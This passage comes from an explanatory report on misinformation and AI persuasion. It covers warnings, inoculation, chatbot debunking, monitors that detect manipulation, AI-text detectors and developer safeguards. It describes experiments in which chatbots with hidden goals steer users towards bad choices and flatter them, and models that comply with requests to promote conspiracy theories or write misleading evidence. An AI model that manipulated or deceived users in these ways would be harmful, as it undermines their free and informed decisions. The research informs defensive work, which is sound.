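Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no clear difference. *Just the Facts* reports a related test, in which researchers told some conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among people who weren't told. The two results may not conflict, because the second study's margin of error is just wide enough to include a halving of the effect. Another possibility is that knowing a chatbot's aim has little effect, but learning that its evidence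 may be one-sided makes people more careful.

General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 after the warnings, which could be chance. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people would still believe an accurate chatbot. Orchinik and Rand chose contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their experiments can't show whether the warnings made people more discerning or just harder to persuade. They say warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

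People also read the notice only once, right before a single conversation. If it appeared above every chat, they might soon stop reading it. In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, a small warning icon made no difference to trust.

### Discernment or doubt?

Training can help people catch more falsehoods either by improving their judgement or by making them reject more of what they read, true or false. The invented numbers in the table show how someone might judge 100 true headlines and 100 false ones before and after each kind of training.

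| Reader | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| After training that only adds doubt | 75 | 34 | 141 |
| After training that improves discernment | 75 | 20 | 155 |

A test that counts only the falsehoods people catch can't distinguish training that improves their judgment from training that only makes them more suspicious. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains how psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell false claims from true ones separately from how readily they call a claim false.

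Extra doubt has a downside because people already doubt a lot of true news. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, but in 203 they made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

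People may trust chatbots too much. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, chatbots usually persuaded participants of wrong answers. A little extra doubt might therefore do less harm in a conversation with a chatbot than in a news feed.

### From McGuire to YouTube

Inoculation, or prebunking, prepares people for misinformation before they see it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, which train the body on a weakened virus. According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, an inoculation often combines a warning that someone may try to mislead people with an advance rebuttal of the misleading arguments. In one study, researchers warned people that some political actors mislead the public about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation before showing it in full.

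This approach requires knowing the falsehood in advance. Later researchers taught people to recognise manipulation techniques instead, so that one lesson could protect them against many falsehoods. In the online game Bad News, players use these techniques to produce their own misinformation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested short videos about techniques such as emotional language, scapegoating and false dichotomies. An example of a false dichotomy is the claim that a city must either close its old bridge to cars or accept that children will die there.

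The researchers also ran videos as adverts on YouTube. Komissarov (2026) reports in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that the videos reached about 5.4 million users at roughly $0.05 per view. At that price, a public body could show a video to ten million voters for about $500,000. Viewers became better at spotting the techniques, but the researchers tested only whether they could identify the technique used in a made-up post, not whether they could tell if a claim was true.

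### Spotting a trick and judging the truth

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested whether learning to notice emotional manipulation also helps people tell true headlines from false ones. In five studies with 7,286 people, they used headlines based on real stories, both true and false, some with emotionally manipulative wording and some without. A video about emotional manipulation helped people notice it but didn't make them any better at judging which headlines were true.

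Discernment improved only when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, which is a reminder to think about whether something is true. A typical prompt asks people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. The idea, as *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains, is that people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy, rather than because they want to deceive anyone.

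The combination worked by making people believe true headlines more. This may be because true news can also be upsetting, so people who have just learned to distrust emotional language need a reminder that such language doesn't make a story false.

Accuracy prompts have also worked alone, but on a different measure. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* found that, across 20 American experiments, they made people less willing to share false headlines. The effect was clear among people who passed at least half of the attention checks, but not significant among the third who passed fewer.

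### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers have pooled the inoculation experiments and reached opposite conclusions. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of news in general.

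*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers improved their judgement, which suggests that some mistakes come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill.

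Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the favourable review came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as fake posts with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more like them would not remove it. Stafford still considers the review rigorous and became more favourable to inoculation after reading it. That seems reasonable for games and videos shown just before a test with similar material, but there is less reason for optimism about ordinary browsing.

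Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested the emotional-language video in a more realistic setting. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and watched either this video or an unrelated one partway through. The inoculation reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was made up and either emotionally manipulative or neutral. The effect disappeared when the researchers added posts with other manipulation techniques or used real tweets. People had evidently learned the lesson but didn't apply it without a cue.

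### From posts to conversations

These trials tested headlines and posts, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Someone talking to a chatbot might find it easier to remember what a video taught them, because they aren't scrolling past dozens of other items. But if they become suspicious, the chatbot can answer their objection with a new argument, which a post can't do.

More importantly, the videos may teach the wrong warning signs. They train people to notice tactics such as frightening language and scapegoating, while chatbots seem to change political opinions mainly by making many factual claims. A chatbot that calmly invents accident figures for an old bridge would use none of these tactics. Lessons for chatbot users would probably need to cover other signs, such as statistics without sources or one-sided evidence.

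### A playbook of misleading claims

To find out which persuasion techniques misinformation uses, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims in 51 languages. Professional fact-checkers had reviewed the claims between 2019 and 2024, and most were false or misleading. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers sorted the techniques into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear appeared together more often than chance would predict.

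Spotting a persuasive technique helps people identify false claims only if the technique is less common in true ones. Good medical advice, for example, also appeals to authority. Guo and colleagues therefore tested a briefing on the techniques with and without a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false.

They randomly gave 749 American adults one of these two briefings, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. Each person then rated how believable they found 20 claims about recent events, on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between a person's average ratings for true and false claims.

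The full briefing, with the reminder, widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and by close to zero for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 in all five groups, so there was no sign that the briefing made people doubt them.

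The gain on unfamiliar topics matters because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, but it is small and uncertain. People reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have influenced their answers. In the groups that learned about the techniques, 85% of people finished the study, compared with 92% in the others, so those who remained may have been more motivated.

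AI models benefited far more than people. When Guo and colleagues gave the same full briefing to GPT-4o-mini, the gap between its belief ratings for true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. The reminder was essential for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, learning about the techniques lowered Gemini's ratings for true claims but not for false ones, so its discernment got worse. The playbook could also help propagandists. Simulated readers rated false claims as slightly more believable when the model that wrote them had used the playbook (2.94, compared with 2.68).

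### Learning from AI's mistakes

AI literacy training teaches people how the technology works and where it fails. Komissarov argues that students learn more from falling for an AI's mistake than from hearing that AI makes mistakes. The argument follows from McGuire's finding that rebutting weakened attacks on a belief protects it better than adding arguments for it.

Komissarov's course lets students run into AI failures, first in creative tasks, where mistakes do little harm, and then in factual and personal ones. Students practise deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or take the question to an expert. Komissarov expects them to go from enthusiasm through disappointment to more careful trust. Students seemed to follow this path, but Komissarov has only informal observations from teaching and calls the idea empirically untested.

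Other evidence on whether experience with AI makes people warier of it is mixed. Frequent AI users were somewhat harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, but in the study by Landes and colleagues, getting off-topic advice from a model didn't make people warier of its next advice. People may learn from a failure only when it has consequences for them.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of practice. Some participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked them to donate to charity, tried to persuade them to give money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels while promoting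 certain ones. No real money changed hands.

The training lowered the odds that a chatbot would succeed by 42%, so someone with a 50% chance of giving in would have about a 37% chance after the training. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

People became harder to persuade in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the training seems to build a general resistance to persuasion. They find it encouraging that trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, but this result may be worrying instead. By the researchers' own count, the hotel chatbot presented information in a biased way in 23.2% of its sentences, compared with 9.4% for the chatbot that asked for money without a cause. The training may have led people to trust a sales pitch that looked like neutral information.

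### Correcting false beliefs with a chatbot

Warnings and training prepare people for falsehoods, but many people already believe some. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Each person first described the theory and the evidence for it, so the model could respond to that person's own reasons.

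Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end at 64. The effect was still there two months later. Costello, Pennycook and Rand report in their description of the study's data that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims as true and none as false.

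By contrast, chatbots' effects on political opinions shrank substantially within a month. People may retain a specific fact, such as why a flag seemed to wave on the moon, more easily than a position on a policy that others keep arguing about.

Later experiments found similar but mostly smaller effects. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested the method on 554 people in Britain and the United States with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but everyone talked to Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares these results with those in *Just the Facts* and in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025).

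| Experiment | Type of belief | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *Just the Facts*, with GPT-4 | Conspiracy theories | 10.9 |
| *Just the Facts*, with GPT-5.2 | Conspiracy theories | 14.6 |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 10 |
| Boissin and colleagues | Other claims that experts reject | 5 |
| Ballot and colleagues, chatbot presented as AI | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | 7 |
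| Ballot and colleagues, chatbot presented as human | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | 13 |

People who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their belief. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it. Most still believed it, but were less certain.

*Just the Facts* also tested which features of the conversation mattered by removing them one at a time. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. A single message that addressed the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. Evidence that addresses the person's reasons therefore seems to matter more than a long exchange.

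These results show that corrections can work on people who receive them, but believers may not seek them out. Participants in *Just the Facts* signed up for a paid study without knowing it was about conspiracy theories. Outside a study, someone convinced that a vaccine is dangerous has little reason to open a chatbot designed to argue otherwise.

### When the corrector is also a persuader

In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, chatbots could correct false beliefs but were usually about as good at creating them. Whether chatbot corrections protect people therefore depends on who decides which beliefs need correcting. Some conspiracies are real, and a government hiding one could instruct a chatbot to talk people out of believing in it.

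The success of the single message offers a partial solution. Experts can't check a live conversation in advance, but they could check and publish written answers to the most common reasons for believing a theory. These answers would be less tailored, however, and *Just the Facts* tested only messages that the AI wrote for a specific person.

Ballot and colleagues' chatbot was nearly twice as effective when people thought it was human, apparently because they saw a human as more neutral. A health agency could make its corrections more effective this way, but only by deceiving the people it wants to inform. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. Boissin and colleagues found no such difference in their earlier experiment. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when the subject is their health,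 and may also have grown warier over time.

If wariness makes accurate corrections less effective, warnings could do the same. Suppose 1,000 people each discuss a factual question with a chatbot. It gives 900 of them accurate information, moving them 10 points towards the truth, and misleads the other 100 by 10 points. On average, the group moves 8 points towards the truth. A warning that halved every effect would reduce that to 4 points, leaving the group less well informed than it would have been without the warning.

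If 900 of the chatbots were misleading instead, the group would move 8 points away from the truth without the warning and only 4 with it. A general warning therefore makes more sense on a chatbot run by an unknown political group than on an assistant that is usually right. A warning that halved only the misleading effects would help in both cases. The group would move 8.5 points toward the truth instead of 8 when most of the chatbots were accurate, and 3.5 points away from it instead of 8 when most were misleading.

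## Can language analysis expose manipulation as it happens?

Software can point out some manipulation during a conversation. In three experiments from 2026, people who saw its warnings were less likely to go along with a manipulative chatbot. But warnings can also put people off good advice, and programs that label single phrases miss arguments that mislead by leaving something out. Detectors of AI-written text now do well in many tests, but they don't show whether the text is true.

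### Labelling techniques in a text

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the city should close its old bridge to cars. The chatbot replies: "Structural engineers say it should close. The council can either close it now or wait for it to collapse. Accidents on the bridge doubled last year." A careful reader might mark the reply like this:

| Words | Label | What the resident would need to know |
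|---|---|---|
| "Structural engineers say it should close" | Appeal to authority | Which engineers said so, and whether others disagree |
| "either close it now or wait for it to collapse" | False choice | The council could repair the bridge or ban only lorries |
| "Accidents on the bridge doubled last year" | Missing context | There were two accidents, up from one |

Software can find the appeal to authority and the false choice from the wording alone. The sentence about accidents is accurate and looks like any other statistic, so a program would need the accident records to detect what is missing.

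The simplest programs look for telltale words, such as common insults, or short runs of letters. Researchers usually grade them with an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a program finds most of the examples and most of its labels are right. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports that a program based on runs of letters scored 0.68 on emotionally loaded language in Polish, but only 0.19 on attacks on someone's reputation.

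Other programs are language models trained further on labelled examples. More recently, researchers have asked general-purpose models which techniques a text contains. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) compared these approaches on 536 news articles in which annotators had marked 14 techniques. The best trained model scored 0.63, and the best prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.64.

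Gemini found 78% of the techniques, but only 54% of its labels were right, so for every 100 techniques in a set of articles, it would find 78 and add about 67 wrong labels. It scored 0.94 on loaded language, but only 0.33 on appeals to authority and 0.29 on false choices, the two techniques in the bridge example that software could find from the wording. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

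Some of these programs are already in tools people can use. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that highlights sentences containing any of 23 techniques. Readers can set the confidence threshold for highlighting. The program's average score across the techniques was only 0.24.

People also disagree about what counts as manipulation, which limits how well any program can detect it. In *CogManip* (2026), people and an AI judge rated how manipulative 1,680 conversations were. Even after the researchers adjusted for some people giving higher scores than others, the correlation between the human and AI ratings was only 0.46.

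### Honest persuasion and misleading facts

Honest writers use many of the same techniques. *PCoT* (2025) reports that AI models found at least one persuasion strategy in 92% of disinformation texts and 72% of credible ones. A tool that warned about every text containing a persuasion strategy would therefore also warn about most credible texts.

Lists of techniques also leave out much of what makes misinformation false. Guo and colleagues compared their list with a standard list of 23 techniques found in news. Most of the 23 had a counterpart in their list, but the standard list describes rhetoric and omits the faking or degrading of evidence that misinformation often also involves.

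Checking each claim separately could catch faked evidence, but not paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, gives the example of a post with accurate figures showing that American poverty fell under Donald Trump and rose under Joe Biden. Readers would probably conclude that the two presidents' policies caused the changes, but the post gave too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes, which also affected poverty.

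Sometimes a text contains a clue that something has been left out. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) discusses a news story about ARD, a German public broadcaster. The story reported that only half of the people surveyed considered ARD's programmes politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it didn't report what the other 28% thought.

Yi gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a claim and a little context. The models could often work out what a reader would conclude, but were much worse at identifying how the message misled, especially when it left something out. A better checker might start from the reader's likely conclusion and look for evidence about it, instead of checking one sentence at a time. This would take longer, which is a drawback in a live conversation.

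### When to interrupt

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a second language model detects manipulation. The model checks each message for five "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their interests, including flattery, favouring a brand and claiming to have human experiences.

In the experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 messages. For example, it warmly praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups of 30.

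| Group | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering. Half of the people without the tool chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. But the warning did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. They flagged hardly any more messages than people without the tool, and were no more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative.

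This is weak evidence that interrupting works better than a briefing. With 30 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 60% could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two kinds of warning. Still, the result gives designers a reason to try a simple warning before a more demanding one.

False alarms were common. In the group with dismissible warnings, the dog barked at about four of the 18 messages the researchers had scripted as not manipulative, and missed about one of the ten scripted as manipulative. Nearly a third of its alerts were false by that standard. The figures on how often people followed suggestions cover only the manipulative messages, so they can't show whether people also rejected good suggestions.

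### Revealing a chatbot's tactics

DISARM gives users a fuller explanation. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, it adds a small tag under any reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Users can click the tag to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it may serve.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. People who used DISARM rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical.

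They therefore noticed more manipulation and believed the chatbots less. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results can't show whether they judged advice better in general or how often DISARM would raise false alarms.

DISARM also took its labels from a source that no ordinary tool would have, a private plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming any tactic it would use. Smith and colleagues also tried to label replies from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11. The 12-point benefit is therefore an estimate of what accurate labels could achieve, and nobody has yet built a program that can supply them for manipulation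 this subtle.

### A second model that gives advice

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of the three tests, because half of the conversations were with honest chatbots. The "warden" is a language model that reads the conversation and privately advises the user when it detects possible manipulation. It can't block or change what the chatbot writes.

Each of the 120 participants made four decisions: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to present and which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four, the chatbot secretly tried to get them to choose badly. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, so protection doesn't seem to require the best model available.

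People using honest chatbots made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. In the hiring task, for instance, the warden flagged an honest adviser for "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate", which a good adviser should do if the candidate has a weakness.

People with a warden judged better overall, but that result depends on half of the chatbots in the experiment being manipulative. Suppose 1,000 people each make a decision with a chatbot's help, and only 50 of the chatbots are manipulative. At the rates in the experiment, a warden would save about 18 people from a bad choice and put about 82 off a good one. The two numbers would be equal if about 200 of the chatbots were manipulative.

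That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. People who refused an honest coding assistant's request usually offered it narrower access instead, so they lost little, whereas giving a dishonest one access to all their files could do them a lot of harm. The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain because the experiment was so small.

A warden that showed people only its high-risk alerts could avoid many false alarms. In simulated conversations between AI models, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk alerts about manipulative agents as about honest ones, but more medium-risk alerts about the honest ones. The simulations also suggest that alerts should give reasons, since manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its concern than when it sent a fixed warning. However, the simulated users followed the warden's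 advice more closely than real people did.

### Getting used to warnings

All three experiments tested people in a single session, when the warnings were new. Smith et al. and Poonsiriwong et al. both cite research showing that people pay less attention to computer security warnings as they see more of them, though changing a warning's appearance can slow this down. In the AI Watchdog experiment, the dog barked at about 23% of the messages that weren't supposed to be manipulative. Someone who got false alarms that often would probably soon ignore the dog.

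A monitor that people do trust creates a different risk. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that it is a second persuader, which its owner could use to steer people. It also has to read every message, so it could learn which users are easiest to influence. The researchers recommend independent audits and running the monitor on the user's own device.

### Was it written by AI?

Some tools try to detect whether an AI wrote a text, rather than whether the text is manipulative. One method is a statistical watermark, which the developer adds as the model writes. In a common version, a secret key marks part of the model's vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green words.

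*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses a typical setting, in which a quarter of the vocabulary is green. An unmarked text of 200 words would then contain about 50 green words. If 80 are green, the text almost certainly has the watermark, because fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would have that many by chance. But if someone rewrites the text and the number falls to 60, the evidence is weak, because about one unmarked text in 16 would have at least that many.

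Researchers are working on watermarks that remain detectable after the text is rewritten, such as the one in *AliMark* (2026), but these won't help detect text from a propagandist who runs an open model without a watermark.

Detectors of AI-written text don't need the developer's help. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the simplest ones measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram learn the differences from large collections of both.

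The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested several on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but other researchers found similarly few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

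Detectors miss much more AI-written text when the language or the model changes. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI-written texts in languages other than English. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts and tested an earlier version of Pangram on them. It missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. AI rewrites of human work like these are harder to detect than texts an AI wrote from scratch.

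Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One trained only on Meta's earlier models caught just 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly every rewrite, but wrongly flagged about one in eight human abstracts. A detector's past accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on new models.

Mixed authorship also causes detectors to disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118, even though the researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI.

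### Why authorship doesn't settle truth

Detecting that AI wrote a text doesn't show whether the text is accurate, since a propagandist can write lies by hand and a careful journalist can use AI to edit an accurate article. AI-written text is already widespread in American newspapers, so readers who took it as a sign of falsehood would doubt a lot of ordinary news. Detection also doesn't help someone asking a chatbot about a vaccine, who already knows that a machine is answering and needs to know whether the answer is right.

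Authorship matters more when a machine pretends to be a person, or when a law requires a label on AI content. If 100 supposed residents demand that the council close a bridge, evidence that AI wrote all their posts would expose the campaign as fake, even if every claim about the bridge were true. But the documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words, much longer than most social media posts, and a short text gives a detector less evidence.

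The models that detect AI writing can also identify people from their writing. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, using only the text of each comment. A council that used such a model to find fake residents could also use it to identify real residents who criticise the council anonymously.

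## What can AI developers change in their models?

Developers can train a model to be accurate, resist flattery and refuse to argue for falsehoods, and they can close the accounts of people who misuse it. Some recent models already decline most requests to mislead. These measures mainly protect users of the developer's own products and do much less to stop propagandists, who can download another model and remove its safeguards.

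### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

El-Sayed and colleagues describe six mechanisms a model can use to persuade, and rank them by how much they threaten a person's ability to decide freely. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as threats, rank highest. Building trust, seeming human and arranging choices to favour one option come next. Personalisation ranks lowest, because tailoring honest arguments to someone's interests does no harm in itself.

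They suggest that developers tackle the riskiest mechanisms first, and they describe several measures for doing so. In 2024, these measures were proposals without trial results.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Testers try to make the model manipulate someone | It finds problems but doesn't fix them |
| Prompting | Standing instructions tell the model not to manipulate | It is fragile, and failures are hard to explain |
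| Classifiers | A second model detects manipulation in replies | Determined users can get around simple versions |
| Training on ratings | The model loses reward for manipulative replies | Raters may miss manipulation, or even like it |
| Interpretability | Researchers look for signs of manipulation inside the model | Large models are very hard to understand |

Developers can design remedies for particular mechanisms of persuasion, such as fearmongering, which means exaggerating a danger to frighten people. Testers could ask a model to terrify parents about an old bridge, then label which replies exaggerate the risk. The developer could train a classifier on those labels and use it to block similar replies, or to penalise the model for them during training. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and turning groups against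 each other.

Sycophancy needs a different remedy because raters who like being agreed with will reward it. Collecting more ratings could therefore make the problem worse. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest having a second AI criticise each answer to help the raters, or training the model to follow a written list of rules.

Suppose raters give a flattering but false answer 8 out of 10 and an accurate one 6. If a checker takes off 3 points whenever it spots a falsehood, the false answer falls to 5 and training favours the accurate one. But if the checker spots only half of all falsehoods, it takes 1.5 points off a false answer on average, which leaves the false answer at 6.5, and training still favours it.

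The six mechanisms don't include making a large number of factual claims, which best explains why chatbots persuaded people in political experiments. A classifier for fearmongering would miss a calm reply full of invented accident figures. Developers therefore need to train models to be accurate as well as to avoid manipulative language.

### Training for accuracy

Some evidence suggests that accuracy training can work. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate successful conversations, the models became more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims also made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them without that instruction.

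Training against sycophancy is harder to judge, because a model that resists users' mistakes may also resist good corrections, as Claude Opus 5 did. A developer that measures only how often a model changes its answer when users disagree could end up with one that resists them whether or not they are right.

El-Sayed and colleagues say that training a model to avoid a behaviour could also have the side effect of making it easier for certain prompts to bring that behaviour out, but that it is unclear how far this happens.

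### Refusing to argue for falsehoods

Models differ widely in how often they comply with requests to write misleading text. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In one test, each model was asked to write 1,320 paragraphs of misleading evidence for false answers to factual questions. EXAONE 4.0.1, an open model from the South Korean company LG, declined 12% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it.

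The models that refused most often seemed to be the most persuasive when they complied. GPT-5.6 Sol's misleading paragraphs convinced another AI, GPT-4.1 mini, 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. People might respond differently. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have refused to argue for the claims that were hardest to defend, which would raise its success rate on the rest. Still, the result suggests that refusal training doesn't remove a model's ability to mislead, and that anyone who gets past the refusals will be able to produce very persuasive propaganda.

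### Usage rules and closed accounts

Some measures apply to users rather than to the model. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it prohibits using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and that it investigates misuse, including influence operations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists account moderation and user verification among the measures the company may apply to models with dangerous abilities.

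Monitoring customers' accounts can catch mass persuasion that refusals miss. A model has no reason to refuse an ordinary request for one post in favour of closing a bridge. But if one customer asks for 5,000 such posts in the voices of 300 invented residents, the pattern of requests reveals a campaign, even if every post is accurate.

However, an AI company sees only what happens on its own service, so an operator who divides the 5,000 posts among five companies will look much less suspicious to each of them. Campaigns also used chatbots to text voters in 2026, so either some AI companies allow this or their rules don't stop everyone.

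### How developers test for manipulation

The cheapest tests use another AI as the target. In MakeMeSay, which OpenAI has used, a model tries to get another AI to say a secret word without the other AI noticing the attempt. In MakeMePay, also used by OpenAI, the model plays a con artist who tries to talk an AI with $100 into donating some of it. Such tests are quick to repeat and can't hurt anyone, but they measure only how well a model persuades other models.

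Google DeepMind also runs tests with people. In the finance part of their nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Participants then either talked to a model or read cards, both of which favoured one fund. They divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. The model changed more participants' preferences than the cards did, and led more participants to stake the bonus.

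The results varied a lot by subject and country. In a health task about food supplements, a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer that tested only British and American participants on politics could badly misjudge the risk in other countries or on other subjects.

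At least one developer has used these tests in deciding whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model manipulated people more effectively than material made without AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models. It stayed below the company's alert threshold, and Google released it.

A model can pass this kind of test and still deceive people on request. When Costello and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to promote conspiracy theories, it usually complied, mostly with false claims. The two results are compatible because Google's threshold concerns a model's ability to cause severe harm on a large scale, not whether it will deceive one person.

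### Do the tests agree?

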